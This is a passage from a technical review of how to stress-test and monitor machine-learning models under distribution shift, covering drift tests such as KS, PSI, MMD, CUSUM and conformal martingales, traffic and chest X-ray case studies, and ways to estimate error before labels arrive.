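Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, combine moving records with reweighting them. The user sets a penalty for each, and the method finds the change with the lowest total penalty that raises the model's loss to a chosen threshold. They give changes to the outcome an infinite penalty, so every moved record keeps its label. Like the fixed targets in TS-Fault, this restriction suits sensor faults but not real changes in the weather.

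They used data on income, health insurance and deaths from COVID-19 to compare models trained in different ways. Models trained to withstand altered inputs were the most stable when the test set a low penalty for changing the values in records. Models trained to give more weight to hard cases did best when the penalty for reweighting records was low. Because the ranking depended on these penalties, an operator who expects both sensor faults and more frequent storms needs to test several penalty settings.

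The search can also show which input a model is most sensitive to. In the income data, both models that Blanchet and colleagues examined were notably sensitive to the variable that marks a person as American Indian. Training a model to withstand changes in that variable alone raised accuracy for the worst-served racial group more than training it to withstand changes in all the racial variables did.

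In *Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations*, Monteiro and Loubes (2026) change the average of an input, such as age, while moving the records as little as possible, and observe how the predictions respond without assuming an outcome. They cannot calculate the model's error because the moved records have no true labels. Their solution also shows that shifting every record by the same amount changes an average with the least movement. An engineer who asked for a winter 2 degrees colder on average would therefore get one in which every day is 2 degrees colder, rather than one with a week of extreme cold.

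How well altered records can stand in for real ones can be partly tested. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) generated versions of medical images as they might have looked from a different scanner or a patient of the other sex, and compared models' performance on these with their performance on real images from the other scanner or group. Performance changed in the same direction on the generated and real images in every scanner comparison and in 83% of the demographic ones. Altering records to test demand forecasts is harder, because the outcome has to change as well as the input.

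*Generative models for decision-making under distributional shift* (2026) uses a generative model to produce a set of worst-case scenarios. Experts can inspect these scenarios and reject any that could not happen, which is harder to do with a single worst-case number.

### How large the ball should be

The results of all these searches depend on how far the changed data is allowed to move from the reference distribution. Thams and colleagues found an average drop in accuracy of 3.8 percentage points under one limit on the size of δ, and about 23 points under a limit four times as large.

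In much of the theory, the radius has a different purpose, which is to protect against having too small a sample from an unchanging world. *Local-discrepancy ambiguity sets for distributionally robust optimization* (2026) describes the usual goal as the smallest ball that contains the true distribution with a stated confidence. In *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), the required radius shrinks towards zero as the data accumulate. For the split between ordinary and disruption days, the standard 95% radius with n independent days is about 1.92/n. With ten years of data, the radius is about 0.0005, so the share of disruption days can rise only from 1% to about 1.3%, and the average error to 2.13%.

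Other methods use more information about possible shifts to set the radius. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) predicts a high quantile of the forecast error from current conditions and uses it as the radius, so the ball can grow when conditions look difficult. It can learn this only if the records contain similar conditions. *Mixed-feature Logistic Regression Robust to Distribution Shifts* (2025) sets the radius from the estimated likelihood of shifts, based on past data or expert judgement.

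The best approach may depend on what the operator knows about the shift. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) finds that a fixed radius works well when the size of the shift is known but its direction is not. Its analysis can favour robust satisficing when the direction is known but the size is very uncertain. This method sets a target loss and limits how quickly the loss may rise above it as the data move away from the reference.

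Even a well-chosen radius doesn't mean the same thing in every problem. Breuer and colleagues describe two risk managers who examine the same bond portfolio, each searching a region that contains 95% of the probability. One uses 150 risk factors to describe interest rates and the other uses 310, and the second finds a maximum loss 1.4 times as high. Fixing the Mahalanobis distance instead of the probability solves this particular problem.

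The plausible share of disruption days also depends on the period. A 20% share means 73 days over a year, which would be extraordinary, but only six over a 30-day month, which one long storm could cause. During the storm itself the share is 100%, so the worst-case average is the 12% error that the operator already knew about.

A larger ball can also change which event is the worst. For the BBB+ franc loans, the worst scenario within a distance of 4 was a weaker franc, which lowered the expected profit to €13,859. Within a distance of 6, the worst was a stronger franc, which led to a loss of €135,203. A bank that tested only the smaller distance would have prepared for a currency move in the wrong direction. Limits on plausibility can make a test milder. When Siemsen and Vilsmeier filtered out extreme forecasts as implausible, the estimated impact on German banks fell.

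Reversing the question at least lets the engineer postpone choosing a radius. The engineer reports that the demand model exceeds its 4% tolerance once disruption days reach 73 a year, and someone who knows the region's weather can judge how likely that is. But the answer covers only the changes the search allowed. Thams and colleagues warn that a reassuring worst case can create false confidence if the search leaves out an important change, such as a storm colder than any on record.

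## Detecting that live data have changed

Since no set of scenarios covers every event, operators also monitor a model while it is running. A monitor compares live data with reference data, which are labelled past records, and raises an alarm when the two differ by more than a set limit. An alarm helps only if it comes in time to change a decision and false alarms are rare enough that staff still respond.

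### Inputs, predictions and errors

An operator can monitor a model's inputs, its predictions or its errors. Suppose the demand model forecasts Tuesday's demand at 9:00 on Monday, and an ice storm arrives at midnight.

| Monitored data | Earliest signal | What can trigger it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Monday, just before the forecast | Unusual weather, missing or frozen readings |
| Predictions | Monday, just after the model runs | Changes in the inputs that affect the forecast |
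| Errors | Tuesday, about 1:00 | Any change that makes the forecast worse |

Monitoring the inputs can reveal the change on Monday if the weather forecast, which is one of the inputs, predicts the storm. A lending model's labels take years to arrive, so the gap between a signal in the inputs and one in the labels is much longer.

The early signals are also less informative, because the inputs, and therefore the predictions, can look normal when P(Y|X) changes. If a burst water main shuts offices on a mild day, only the errors will change. An ice storm changes the inputs, so an input monitor will probably raise an alarm, but the operator still won't know how far off the forecast will be. Estimating that before the outcomes arrive takes further assumptions, which the next section covers.

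A model's measured errors are reliable only if the recorded outcomes are. During Winter Storm Uri, power cuts held recorded load far below what customers wanted to use, so a perfect forecast of that demand would have looked far too high.

### Comparing a batch of new data with old data

One way to detect a change is to collect a batch of recent records and compare it with the reference data. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test does this for one variable. It uses the cumulative distribution F(z), the share of values at or below z, and finds the largest gap between the old and new shares:

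D = max over z of |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|

In an invented example, 10% of the reference hours are below 0 °C, 60% are between 0 and 15 °C, and 30% are warmer. In the latest batch, the shares are 30%, 60% and 10%. At 0 °C the cumulative shares are 10% and 30%, so D, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, is at least 0.20.

The population stability index (PSI), common in banking, compares the shares in each band directly. If a band holds a share p of the old data and q of the new, the index is the sum over all bands

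PSI = Σ (q − p) · ln(q/p)

In the example, the population stability index is 0.2 · ln 3 + 0 + 0.2 · ln 3, or about 0.44. A common rule of thumb treats anything above 0.25 as a major change. The index equals the KL divergence from old to new plus the divergence from new to old, so it is infinite if a band is empty in only one of the two datasets. Its value also depends on how the engineer draws the bands.

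Neither measure fully reflects how far the values have moved. If a faulty sensor changes the coldest 1% of readings from −5 °C to −50 °C, D is at most 0.01. The Wasserstein distance, which does reflect how far they moved, is 0.45 °C. For a single variable and two samples of equal size, the engineer can calculate it by sorting both samples, pairing their values in order, and averaging the gaps between the pairs' values.

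Tests on single variables miss new combinations of familiar values, such as strong wind on a freezing day. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all variables at once. It starts from a similarity score for two records, which is 1 if they are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Then

MMD² = (average similarity of two old records) + (average similarity of two new records) − 2 · (average similarity of an old and a new record)

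If nothing has changed, an old and a new record are on average as similar as two old ones, so the result is close to zero. To judge whether a value is large, the engineer shuffles the "old" and "new" labels many times and counts how often the shuffled data give a value at least as high.

Another multivariate method is to train a classifier to tell old records from new ones, much as Ben-David and colleagues do to approximate their divergence. The engineer trains it on half the records and tests it on the rest. If nothing has changed and the test set is split evenly between old and new records, the classifier should be right about 50% of the time. With 1,000 test records, its accuracy would exceed 52.6% by chance only 5% of the time. The engineer can then inspect the records that the classifier scores as most likely to be new.

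In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared such tests on images of digits and everyday objects. They added noise, rotated the images or removed some or all of one class, and varied the number of new images available. The table shows the share of these shifts that each test detected.

| Test | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on the model's predictions | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
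| KS tests on the raw images | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| MMD on compressed images | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Classifier for old and new | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

Tests that compared the model's predictions worked best on average across shifts of very different sizes, and the operator already has those predictions. These tests detected more than half of the large shifts with only 20 images, but needed 10,000 to detect a similar share of the small ones.

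For an hourly demand model, 100 records take more than four days to collect, so a three-day storm would end first. Successive hours also resemble each other, so 100 hourly records carry less information than 100 independent images. Rabanser and colleagues left the problem of correlated live data to future work.

### Detectors that update with every observation

A sequential detector doesn't wait for a full batch. It adds each new observation to a running total and raises an alarm when the total crosses a threshold. The best-known example is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. The engineer first standardizes each error by subtracting the usual mean and dividing by the usual standard deviation, which gives z. The total is then

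Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

and the alarm sounds when Cₜ exceeds h. The allowance k is the part of each deviation that the detector ignores, so that ordinary noise keeps pulling the total back to zero. A parallel total with the sign of z reversed detects errors in the other direction.

Suppose the demand model's daily average error (demand minus forecast) usually has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 100 MW. The operator sets k at 0.5 and h at 5. If the ice storm makes the forecast 600 MW too low, z is 6 and the total jumps from 0 to 5.5, so the alarm sounds on the first day. If a new factory instead makes forecasts 100 MW too low on average, the total rises by about 0.5 a day and takes about ten days to reach 5.

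Published figures support this estimate. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on quality control, gives the average number of observations before an alarm with these settings and compares these settings with a rule that flags any single reading more than three standard deviations from the mean.

| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | CUSUM | Three-standard-deviation rule |
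|---|---|---|
| 0 (every alarm is false) | 465 | 370 |
| 0.5 | 38 | 155 |
| 1 | 10.4 | 43.9 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 1.0 |

CUSUM detects small shifts much faster than the simple rule and large ones slightly more slowly, so engineers often run both. These averages include the usual noise around the shifted mean. If the storm moves the mean by six standard deviations, the first observation will still be below 5.5, too low to trigger the alarm, about 31% of the time. The alarm will then almost always come on the second observation.

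The total can also stay high long after the event. Three storm days, each with a z of 6, bring it to 16.5. It then falls by 0.5 each ordinary day, so it takes 23 days to return to 5. Operators therefore usually reset it after an alarm.

The Page-Hinkley test is the same as CUSUM, except that it estimates the usual mean from the data as they arrive. It adds up each value's deviation from this running average, minus a small tolerance, and raises an alarm when the sum rises more than a set amount above its lowest point. The engineer doesn't have to choose a mean, but the running average gradually adjusts to a slow change, which makes the change harder to detect.

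ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, keeps a window of recent values and tries every way of cutting it into an older and a newer part. If the two averages differ by more than

ε = √(ln(4n/δ) / (2m))

it discards the older part. Here the values run from 0 to 1, n is the length of the window, δ sets the rate of false alarms, and 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁, where n₀ and n₁ are the lengths of the two parts. With a window of 1,000 hours, the last 24 of them in a storm, and δ at 5%, ε is about 0.49. The average would have to move by almost half its possible range. Common versions use the variance of the data to set a tighter limit, but a short event after a long calm period remains hard to detect.

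### Betting against the absence of change

Conformal test martingales treat monitoring as a betting game. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, explain the standard version before extending it. Each new error gets a p-value, roughly the share of errors so far that are at least as large. If the data have not changed, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that the next p-value will be low. After each observation the gambler's wealth changes by a factor of

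1 + ε · (p − 0.5)

with ε = −1 for a bet on low values. A p-value of 0.02 multiplies the wealth by 1.48, and one of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. If nothing has changed, no strategy can expect to make money. By a theorem known as Ville's inequality, the chance that wealth ever reaches c times its starting value is then at most 1/c. An operator who waits for a hundredfold gain has at most a 1% chance of a false alarm, however long the monitoring lasts. CUSUM, by contrast, is certain to raise a false alarm eventually.

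This guarantee makes detection slower. Each bet can multiply the wealth by at most 1.5, so a hundredfold gain takes at least 12 observations, even in a disruption with errors far beyond anything on record. The guarantee requires that the order of the data carry no information while nothing has changed. Hourly forecast errors usually violate this requirement, because if the forecast for 14:00 is too low, the one for 15:00 probably is too.

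### Delay, false alarms and decisions

Lowering the threshold on any of these detectors makes it react faster but also raises more false alarms. For CUSUM with an allowance of 0.5, a standard approximation shows that raising the threshold from 5 to 6 lengthens the average time between false alarms from about 465 observations to about 1,290, while adding only two observations to the delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation. The extra delay is often acceptable when the change is slow and lasting, but in a storm, waiting for two more daily observations may take up most of the event.

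The period each observation covers also matters. With daily errors, 465 observations take about 15 months, but with hourly errors they take 19 days, and fewer still if the errors are correlated.

Even a detector that responds immediately to forecast errors can raise an alarm too late, because most of the delay comes from waiting for the outcome. Suppose the operator decides each afternoon which power plants to prepare for the next day, and the ice storm arrives as Tuesday begins. Tuesday's average error can't be calculated until the day ends, after the operator has planned for Wednesday. Hourly errors could raise an alarm at 1:00 on Tuesday, in time to reconsider Wednesday's forecast. But only an alarm based on Monday's inputs or predictions could come early enough to change Tuesday's plan.

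### Why monitors raise too many alarms

A statistical test measures whether a difference is larger than chance would produce, and with enough data it will detect differences that are too small to matter. At the usual 5% level, the KS test needs a gap of about

1.36 · √(2/n)

between the cumulative distributions, where n is the number of records on each side. With 100 records a side, the gap has to reach 19 percentage points. With 100,000, a gap of 0.6 points is enough. A rise in the share of freezing hours from 10.0% to 10.6% would then count as significant, although it would hardly affect the model's average error.

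Running many tests makes false alarms more likely. An operator who tests 200 inputs a day at the 5% level will get about ten false alarms a day when nothing has changed. If the tests are independent, a day without a false alarm will come about once in 78 years. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so that the chance of any false alarm on a given day is at most 5%. But each input then has to change more to trigger an alarm. With 100 records in each sample, the gap needed to trigger one grows from 19 to 30 percentage points.

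Most of a drift monitor's alarms can be false, because disruptions are rare. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm on every disruption day and on 5% of ordinary days. In a year with three or four disruption days, it will raise about 18 false alarms, so only about one alarm in six will be real.

Seasons also cause false alarms. A monitor that compares January with the whole previous year will flag every winter, and one that compares each month with the month before will flag spring and autumn. Comparing January with earlier Januaries avoids both problems, but ten years of data include only 310 January days, and a past cold spell in those days makes the next one look less unusual.

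The baseline for errors should also vary by season. Suppose the errors' standard deviation is 60 MW in summer and 140 MW in winter, but the operator uses 100 MW all year. A limit of three standard deviations, or 300 MW, will produce a false alarm on about one winter day in 31, instead of one in 370. In summer, a miss of 200 MW will go unnoticed, even though it is more than three times the usual deviation.

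Engineers find these limits hard to set. For *Operationalizing Machine Learning*, Shankar and colleagues (2022) interviewed 18 machine-learning engineers, many of whom continuously monitored inputs and predictions. The engineers described simple checks, such as upper and lower bounds, the share of missing values and whether each record has the expected columns, but found it difficult to decide when a more complex measure should trigger an alert. One said that "no one knows how to set those predicate values", meaning the conditions that trigger alerts, and that companies employ whole teams to keep evaluating their models.

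More recent evidence suggests that the problem persists. *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 91 practitioners in 11 countries. Respondents described trouble setting thresholds, extra work and alert fatigue, in which people get so many alerts that they stop paying attention to them. Most preferred automated monitoring, but many still checked by hand because the tools were too complex or did not suit their systems. The survey cannot show how common false alarms are, because it relied on volunteers and members of a paid online panel, and asked about their experiences rather than counting their alerts. An earlier survey of 188 practitioners, described in the same paper, found that organisations did not monitor most of their deployed models.

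### Large shifts that did not raise error

Operators could reduce the number of alerts by responding only to the largest shifts, if larger shifts did more harm. In *Severe but Harmless*, Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026) tested whether this is so for road traffic. They used two time-series foundation models, Chronos-2 and TimesFM, without further training, on data from 1,248 sensors in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area and San Diego. The Los Angeles and Bay Area data record speeds, and the San Diego data record the number of vehicles every 15 minutes.

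For each dataset they created three shifts: from weekdays to weekends, from peak to off-peak hours, and from one group of sensors to sensors elsewhere in the region. They measured the size of each shift as the Wasserstein distance between the raw readings and compared each model's mean absolute error before and after the shift.

| Dataset | Shift | Wasserstein distance | Chronos-2 error | TimesFM error |
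|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | Weekend | 4.3 | −1.5% | −4.5% |
| Los Angeles | Off-peak | 6.8 | −28.3% | −35.5% |
| Los Angeles | Other location | 5.5 | +18.7% | +20.6% |
| Bay Area | Weekend | 4.2 | −51.4% | −48.1% |
| Bay Area | Off-peak | 7.4 | −52.9% | −54.7% |
| Bay Area | Other location | 3.5 | −19.9% | −20.1% |
| San Diego | Weekend | 55.1 | +28.6% | +8.4% |
| San Diego | Off-peak | 142.2 | −33.7% | −35.2% |
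| San Diego | Other location | 92.6 | −26.1% | −25.7% |

The distances are in miles per hour for the first two datasets and in vehicles per 15 minutes for San Diego, so they are comparable only within a dataset. Seven of the nine shifts did not raise either model's error. The shift to off-peak hours had the largest distance in every dataset, but both models became more accurate under it. In San Diego, the shift to weekends had the smallest distance, yet it raised the error of Chronos-2 by 29%. The KS statistic and the difference in means were no better at identifying the harmful shifts.

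The San Diego weekend increase is less certain for TimesFM than for Chronos-2. When Bishi and colleagues resampled the days, it ranged from −2% to 20% for TimesFM, which includes no change, and from 13% to 45% for Chronos-2. Grouping the sensors differently made the San Diego location shift harmful, leaving six harmless shifts out of nine. Across the nine shifts, the rank correlation between distance and change in error was −0.47, which could easily arise by chance with so few cases. The data are therefore no evidence that larger shifts do more harm, but they also don't establish that larger shifts do less harm.

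The choice of error measure also affects the results. Absolute errors are smaller off-peak partly because there is less traffic, but relative to the number of vehicles, Chronos-2's error in San Diego was 63% higher off-peak than at peak hours. When Bishi and colleagues compared each model with a simple historical average, to allow for how hard each period was to predict, the correlation was close to zero.

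### Why normalization separates distance from error

Part of the explanation is the way these models process their inputs. Before forecasting, they subtract the mean of the recent history and divide by its standard deviation, and afterwards they reverse both steps. If x is the history, m(x) its mean and s(x) its standard deviation, the forecast is

f(x) = s(x) · g((x − m(x)) / s(x)) + m(x)

where g is the neural network. Now multiply every value in the history by a positive number a and add b. The mean becomes a · m(x) + b and the standard deviation becomes a · s(x), so the network receives

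(ax + b − a · m(x) − b) / (a · s(x)) = (x − m(x)) / s(x)

This is the same input as before, so g returns the same output. Reversing the normalization with the new mean and standard deviation gives

f(ax + b) = a · s(x) · g((x − m(x)) / s(x)) + a · m(x) + b = a · f(x) + b

If demand is 1,000 MW higher both over the past weeks and tomorrow, the forecast is also 1,000 MW higher, so the error is unchanged even though the Wasserstein distance is 1,000 MW. Bishi and colleagues confirmed that the released models behave this way. Doubling the input values doubled Chronos-2's forecasts exactly, and adding 1,000 to the input values changed its error by less than 1%, a difference they attribute to rounding.

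The proof covers only changes that affect the history and the outcome alike. On the first day of a cold spell, the history is still ordinary, so if demand rises by 1,000 MW, the distance is again 1,000 MW, but the forecast does not change and the error can grow by the full 1,000 MW. The proof also does not cover changes in the shape of the daily pattern. Normalization is only part of the explanation, because distances calculated after removing each window's mean and scale were no better at identifying the harmful shifts.

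In the San Diego failure, Chronos-2's error rose by 67% on Saturdays and 2% on Sundays. This may be because the model receives only the last 128 hours of history, which on a Saturday morning come almost entirely from weekdays but on a Sunday include all of Saturday.

Attempts to repair the model without weekend data did not work. A method that adapts Chronos-2 to each new history reduced its weekday loss by 13% but raised its weekend error from 26.1 to 27.8 vehicles. A conventional traffic model had an average error of about 29 when trained only on weekdays, and about 15 when trained on an equally large sample that included weekends. The historical average had a weekend error of 21.6, lower than either foundation model's. Using Chronos-2 on weekdays and the historical average on weekends therefore worked better than using either foundation model every day.

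That solution depends on knowing in advance when a weekend will come. All nine shifts were weekends, quieter hours or other locations, and none was a disaster. An operator can't rank shifts by distance alone, but it doesn't follow from these results that the large shift caused by an ice storm would be harmless. Bishi and colleagues also cite a study that found a correlation above 0.60 between Wasserstein distance and foundation models' loss across different datasets. The measure may work better for comparing whole datasets than for ranking changes within one.

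### The arrival of COVID-19 in chest X-rays

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) uses 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital system in Ontario to replay the disruption that COVID-19 brought to hospital imaging in March 2020. A model checked each image for 14 conditions. COVID-19 was new, its typical pattern in the lungs had previously been uncommon, and fewer people were coming in with other illnesses.

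Kore and colleagues monitored the model's AUROC, which measures how well it ranks patients with a condition above those without it. They also ran an MMD test on a compressed version of each image combined with the model's predictions, an approach based on work by Rabanser and colleagues. Each comparison used 500 images from one 30-day period and 500 from another, with 30 days between them. The AUROC stayed fairly stable through the first wave. The MMD test detected both the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the wave, but with a delay.

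Much of that delay was probably unavoidable, since a 30-day window fills gradually with new cases. The researchers also had to lengthen the window when it contained fewer than 500 images. In a separate experiment, they artificially increased the share of men. The test never detected the change with 500 images in each of the two sets being compared, but with 4,000 in each it did so after a 40% increase. A small hospital might need months to collect 4,000 images.

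Sensitivity also varied between patient groups. With 4,000 images, the test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but detected an increase in patients over 65 only when it reached 30%. The researchers could not explain the difference. A hospital that relied on such a test could miss a change affecting mainly older patients.

Kore and colleagues argue, with good reason, that such an alarm should prompt a new evaluation even if the AUROC is stable. The AUROC measures only ranking, and here it was averaged over the 14 conditions the model was built to find, which did not include COVID-19. In the researchers' artificial shifts, scores for single conditions changed more than the averages did.

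Input monitoring can also reveal that an error estimate is out of date. Kore and colleagues describe a hospital that measures a model's error each month on a fixed sample of patients. Suppose 90% of the hospital's patients are men, so the sample has 90 men and 10 women, and the model is wrong for 8% of men and 20% of women. The measured error is 9.2%. If women later make up 90% of patients, the true error rises to 18.8%, but the error measured on the sample stays at 9.2%.

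A later study of chest X-rays, *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, examines what an alarm justifies when monitors disagree. It cites guidance that hospitals should link monitoring to a response they have declared in advance. Without one, staff who get a drift alarm while AUROC is stable have no clear basis for deciding what to do.

### Ignoring shifts that the model can handle

Prinster and colleagues tried to make the detector itself distinguish harmless shifts from harmful ones. A standard conformal martingale raises an alarm at any change in the distribution of errors, even when a run of easy cases makes the errors smaller. Their version weights the past records by how common similar inputs have become, as Shimodaira's correction does, and calculates each p-value from the weighted records. If only the mix of familiar inputs has changed and the weights are accurate, all p-values remain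 equally likely and the gambler makes no money. If the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, or the inputs move far beyond the records, the weights cannot compensate and the gambler's wealth grows.

One test used a survey of medical spending and changed the mix of people after the 500th live record. The model's 90% prediction intervals still contained at least 90% of the outcomes, so the change was harmless. The standard martingale still raised an alarm, but the weighted one did not. In a test with photographs, the weighted martingale raised no alarm after a slight change in brightness but did raise one when most of the images were severely altered.

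The table compares the weighted martingale with an earlier method that directly tracks how often outcomes fall outside their prediction intervals. It shows the average number of observations each method needed to raise an alarm after the relation between inputs and outcomes changed. Both had a 1% limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

| Dataset | Weighted martingale | Tracking interval misses |
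|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 |

The improvement is large, but 116 hourly observations still take almost five days to collect. Under a weaker guarantee, which limits only how often false alarms occur on average, the weighted martingale's delays fell to between 102 and 156 observations. These delays apply to the changes tested in the experiments, and a more severe change could raise an alarm sooner. The method also needs the true outcome to compute each p-value, so it can't give a warning before outcomes are known.

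A second martingale monitors only the inputs and helps diagnose the cause of an alarm. If both raise an alarm, Prinster and colleagues attribute the problem to an extreme change in the inputs. If only the main one does, they attribute it to concept drift. An ice storm that brings record cold and closes offices would trigger both, so a forecaster following this rule would blame the cold even if the closures caused most of the error.

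Early versions of the paper also omitted an assumption the theory needs, that each new observation may depend on which values came before but not on their order. The researchers later found a three-observation counterexample to the uncorrected theory. They say their experiments are unaffected because the assumption holds for the kind of shift they tested. It would usually fail for hourly demand, because recent hours predict the next one better than earlier hours do.

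## Estimating a model's error before outcomes arrive

After an alarm from an input monitor, the operator still has to find out whether the model's error has risen. Measuring the error requires labels, which often arrive too late to help. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives three examples. A bank may confirm a fraud only after an investigation, a customer's report or a disputed payment. A subscription service learns that it has lost a customer only after a period of inactivity, and a lender sees a default months after granting the loan. Some labels never arrive. For example, a lender cannot observe whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid.

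Several methods estimate a model's current error from labelled past data and unlabelled live data. Each replaces the missing outcomes with an assumption about what the disruption has changed.

### Why unlabelled data are not enough

In the earlier closure example, the forecast for a working day at −10 °C is off by 60 MW if offices are open and by 540 MW if they are shut. Suppose the model receives identical daily inputs in two cold spells, but offices stay open throughout the first and are shut throughout the second.

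A method that uses only the inputs, the forecasts and past records receives the same numbers in both cold spells, so it gives the same estimate for both. If it estimates 60 MW, it is right about the first and 480 MW too low for the second. An estimate of 300 MW minimises the largest possible mistake but is still wrong by 240 MW both times. More unlabelled data would not help, because the two cold spells differ only in their outcomes.

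*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this for classifiers. When the past joint distribution P(X,Y) and the new input distribution P(X) are known perfectly, a method meant for any classifier can determine the new accuracy if and only if its assumptions about the shift leave exactly one possible P(Y|X) for the new data. So no single method works for every kind of shift.

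Even knowing that the change is either a covariate shift or a label shift is not enough to estimate the error, because the same sensor readings can fit both and each implies a different error rate. In the earlier transformer example, 1% of transformers are normally failing, and a warning pattern appears in 80% of failing transformers and 4% of healthy ones. A classifier flags every transformer with the pattern. After a heat wave, the share with the pattern rises from 4.8% to 7.8%. Under label shift, 5% of transformers must now be failing, and the classifier misclassifies 4.8% of all transformers. Under covariate shift, a transformer with the pattern still has a 17% chance of failing. Only 1.5% of transformers are then failing, and the classifier misclassifies 6.7% of all transformers.

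### Reweighting past errors

Importance weighting assumes covariate shift. Shimodaira's weights, which correct a model's training, can also correct its error estimate. Each past record gets the weight

w(x) = P_live(x) / P_past(x)

and the estimated error is the weighted average of the past errors. Engineers usually don't know the two distributions, so they estimate the ratio, for example with a classifier that separates old records from new ones.

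Suppose the reference data cover a year with four storm days, and storms make up half of the live period. The four storm days then share half of the total weight, or 0.125 each, and the 361 ordinary days share the other half, or about 0.0014 each. With the running example's errors of 2% and 12%, the estimated average error is 7%. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted days that would give roughly the same precision:

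(Σw)² / Σw² = 1 / (4 · 0.125² + 361 · 0.0014²) ≈ 16

A year of data now gives an estimate about as precise as one from 16 days. Even that overstates its precision, because the storm half of the estimate comes from only four days, which may all belong to one storm.

Engineers often cap the weights so that a few records don't dominate the estimate. In this example, the ratio w(x) is about 46 for a storm day and 0.5 for an ordinary one. Leest and colleagues used a cap of 5 in their main experiments. That cap would lower the estimate here from 7% to 3%, so the model would appear to be within its 4% tolerance.

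*Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) replaces the covariate shift assumption with one that lets the outcomes and a few inputs shift together. This is more realistic than letting only one of them shift, but an operator without outcomes still cannot check that the other inputs behave as the method requires.

### Using the model's confidence

Many classifiers attach a probability to each prediction. If these probabilities are calibrated, 90% of the predictions made with 90% confidence are correct, so the average confidence estimates the model's accuracy. Confidence-based performance estimation extends this to other scores by using the probabilities to estimate how many predictions of each class are correct and incorrect.

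Suppose a lender's model gives 900 borrowers a 2% risk of default and 100 borrowers a 30% risk, and predicts that all 1,000 will repay. The lender should expect 18 + 30 = 48 wrong predictions. If next month's borrowers include 700 at 2% and 300 at 30%, the expected number rises to 14 + 90 = 104. This estimate correctly reflects the new mix of borrowers. But if a recession also doubles the risk in both groups, 208 predictions will be wrong, and the estimate will stay at 104 because it still uses the 2% and 30% risks.

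*Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) states that the method rests on two assumptions, calibrated probabilities and no concept drift. The paper also says that the method may understate changes in performance under concept drift, and that the method was less accurate in preliminary tests on other real datasets with such drift.

Garg and colleagues proposed average thresholded confidence, which does not assume the model's probabilities are accurate. The engineer chooses a confidence threshold so that the share of past predictions below it equals the model's past error rate. If the model got 8% of past predictions wrong and 8% of past predictions had a confidence below 0.7, the threshold is 0.7. The share of live predictions below the threshold is then the estimated error rate, so if 20% fall below 0.7, the estimate is 20%. This assumes that the share below the threshold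 still equals the error rate after the shift.

Another method is to train two models on the same data with different random seeds and use the share of cases on which they disagree as the error estimate. This fails when both models make the same mistake. In the closure example, when offices are shut, two demand models trained without closures among their inputs would make nearly the same forecast, and both would be wrong by about 540 MW.

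Garg and colleagues compared these methods on images and text. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between estimated and true accuracy for models calibrated on past data.

| Shift | Importance weighting | Average confidence | Disagreement | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs, natural shifts | 6.5 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images | 4.3 | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
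| Product reviews | 2.3 | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Living things, familiar subgroups | 11.1 | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new subgroups | 27.0 | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |

Thresholded confidence was the most accurate method in every row, but its error nearly tripled when familiar classes contained subgroups missing from the training data. A forecaster would face a similar problem with a new kind of storm.

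Later comparisons found no method that was consistently best. In *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025) used synthetic data with covariate shift and found that plain average confidence often beat more complex methods, although the ranking depended heavily on the case. In *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2025) introduced a newer method for tabular data. In slides on that work, Kivimäki (2025) reports that it gave the best estimates across more than 900 combinations of census datasets and models, but that it may fail if P(Y|X) changes or if live inputs fall outside the range of past ones.

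These methods are for classifiers. The width of a demand forecast's prediction intervals could be used in a similar way, but the widths can be wrong when they matter, as they were for the Bay Area traffic transitions.

### Tests for harmful shift

An operator may not need an exact error estimate, only an alarm when the error exceeds a tolerance. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, propose a test that raises the alarm when

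lower limit on live error > upper limit on past error + tolerance

The upper limit is the error on held-out data plus an allowance for sampling noise. The lower limit is the average live error minus an allowance large enough that the limit holds throughout monitoring with a stated probability. The operator can therefore check the result after every record without making false alarms more likely. The test works for any kind of shift, including concept drift, but it needs some labels, which can arrive late and in batches.

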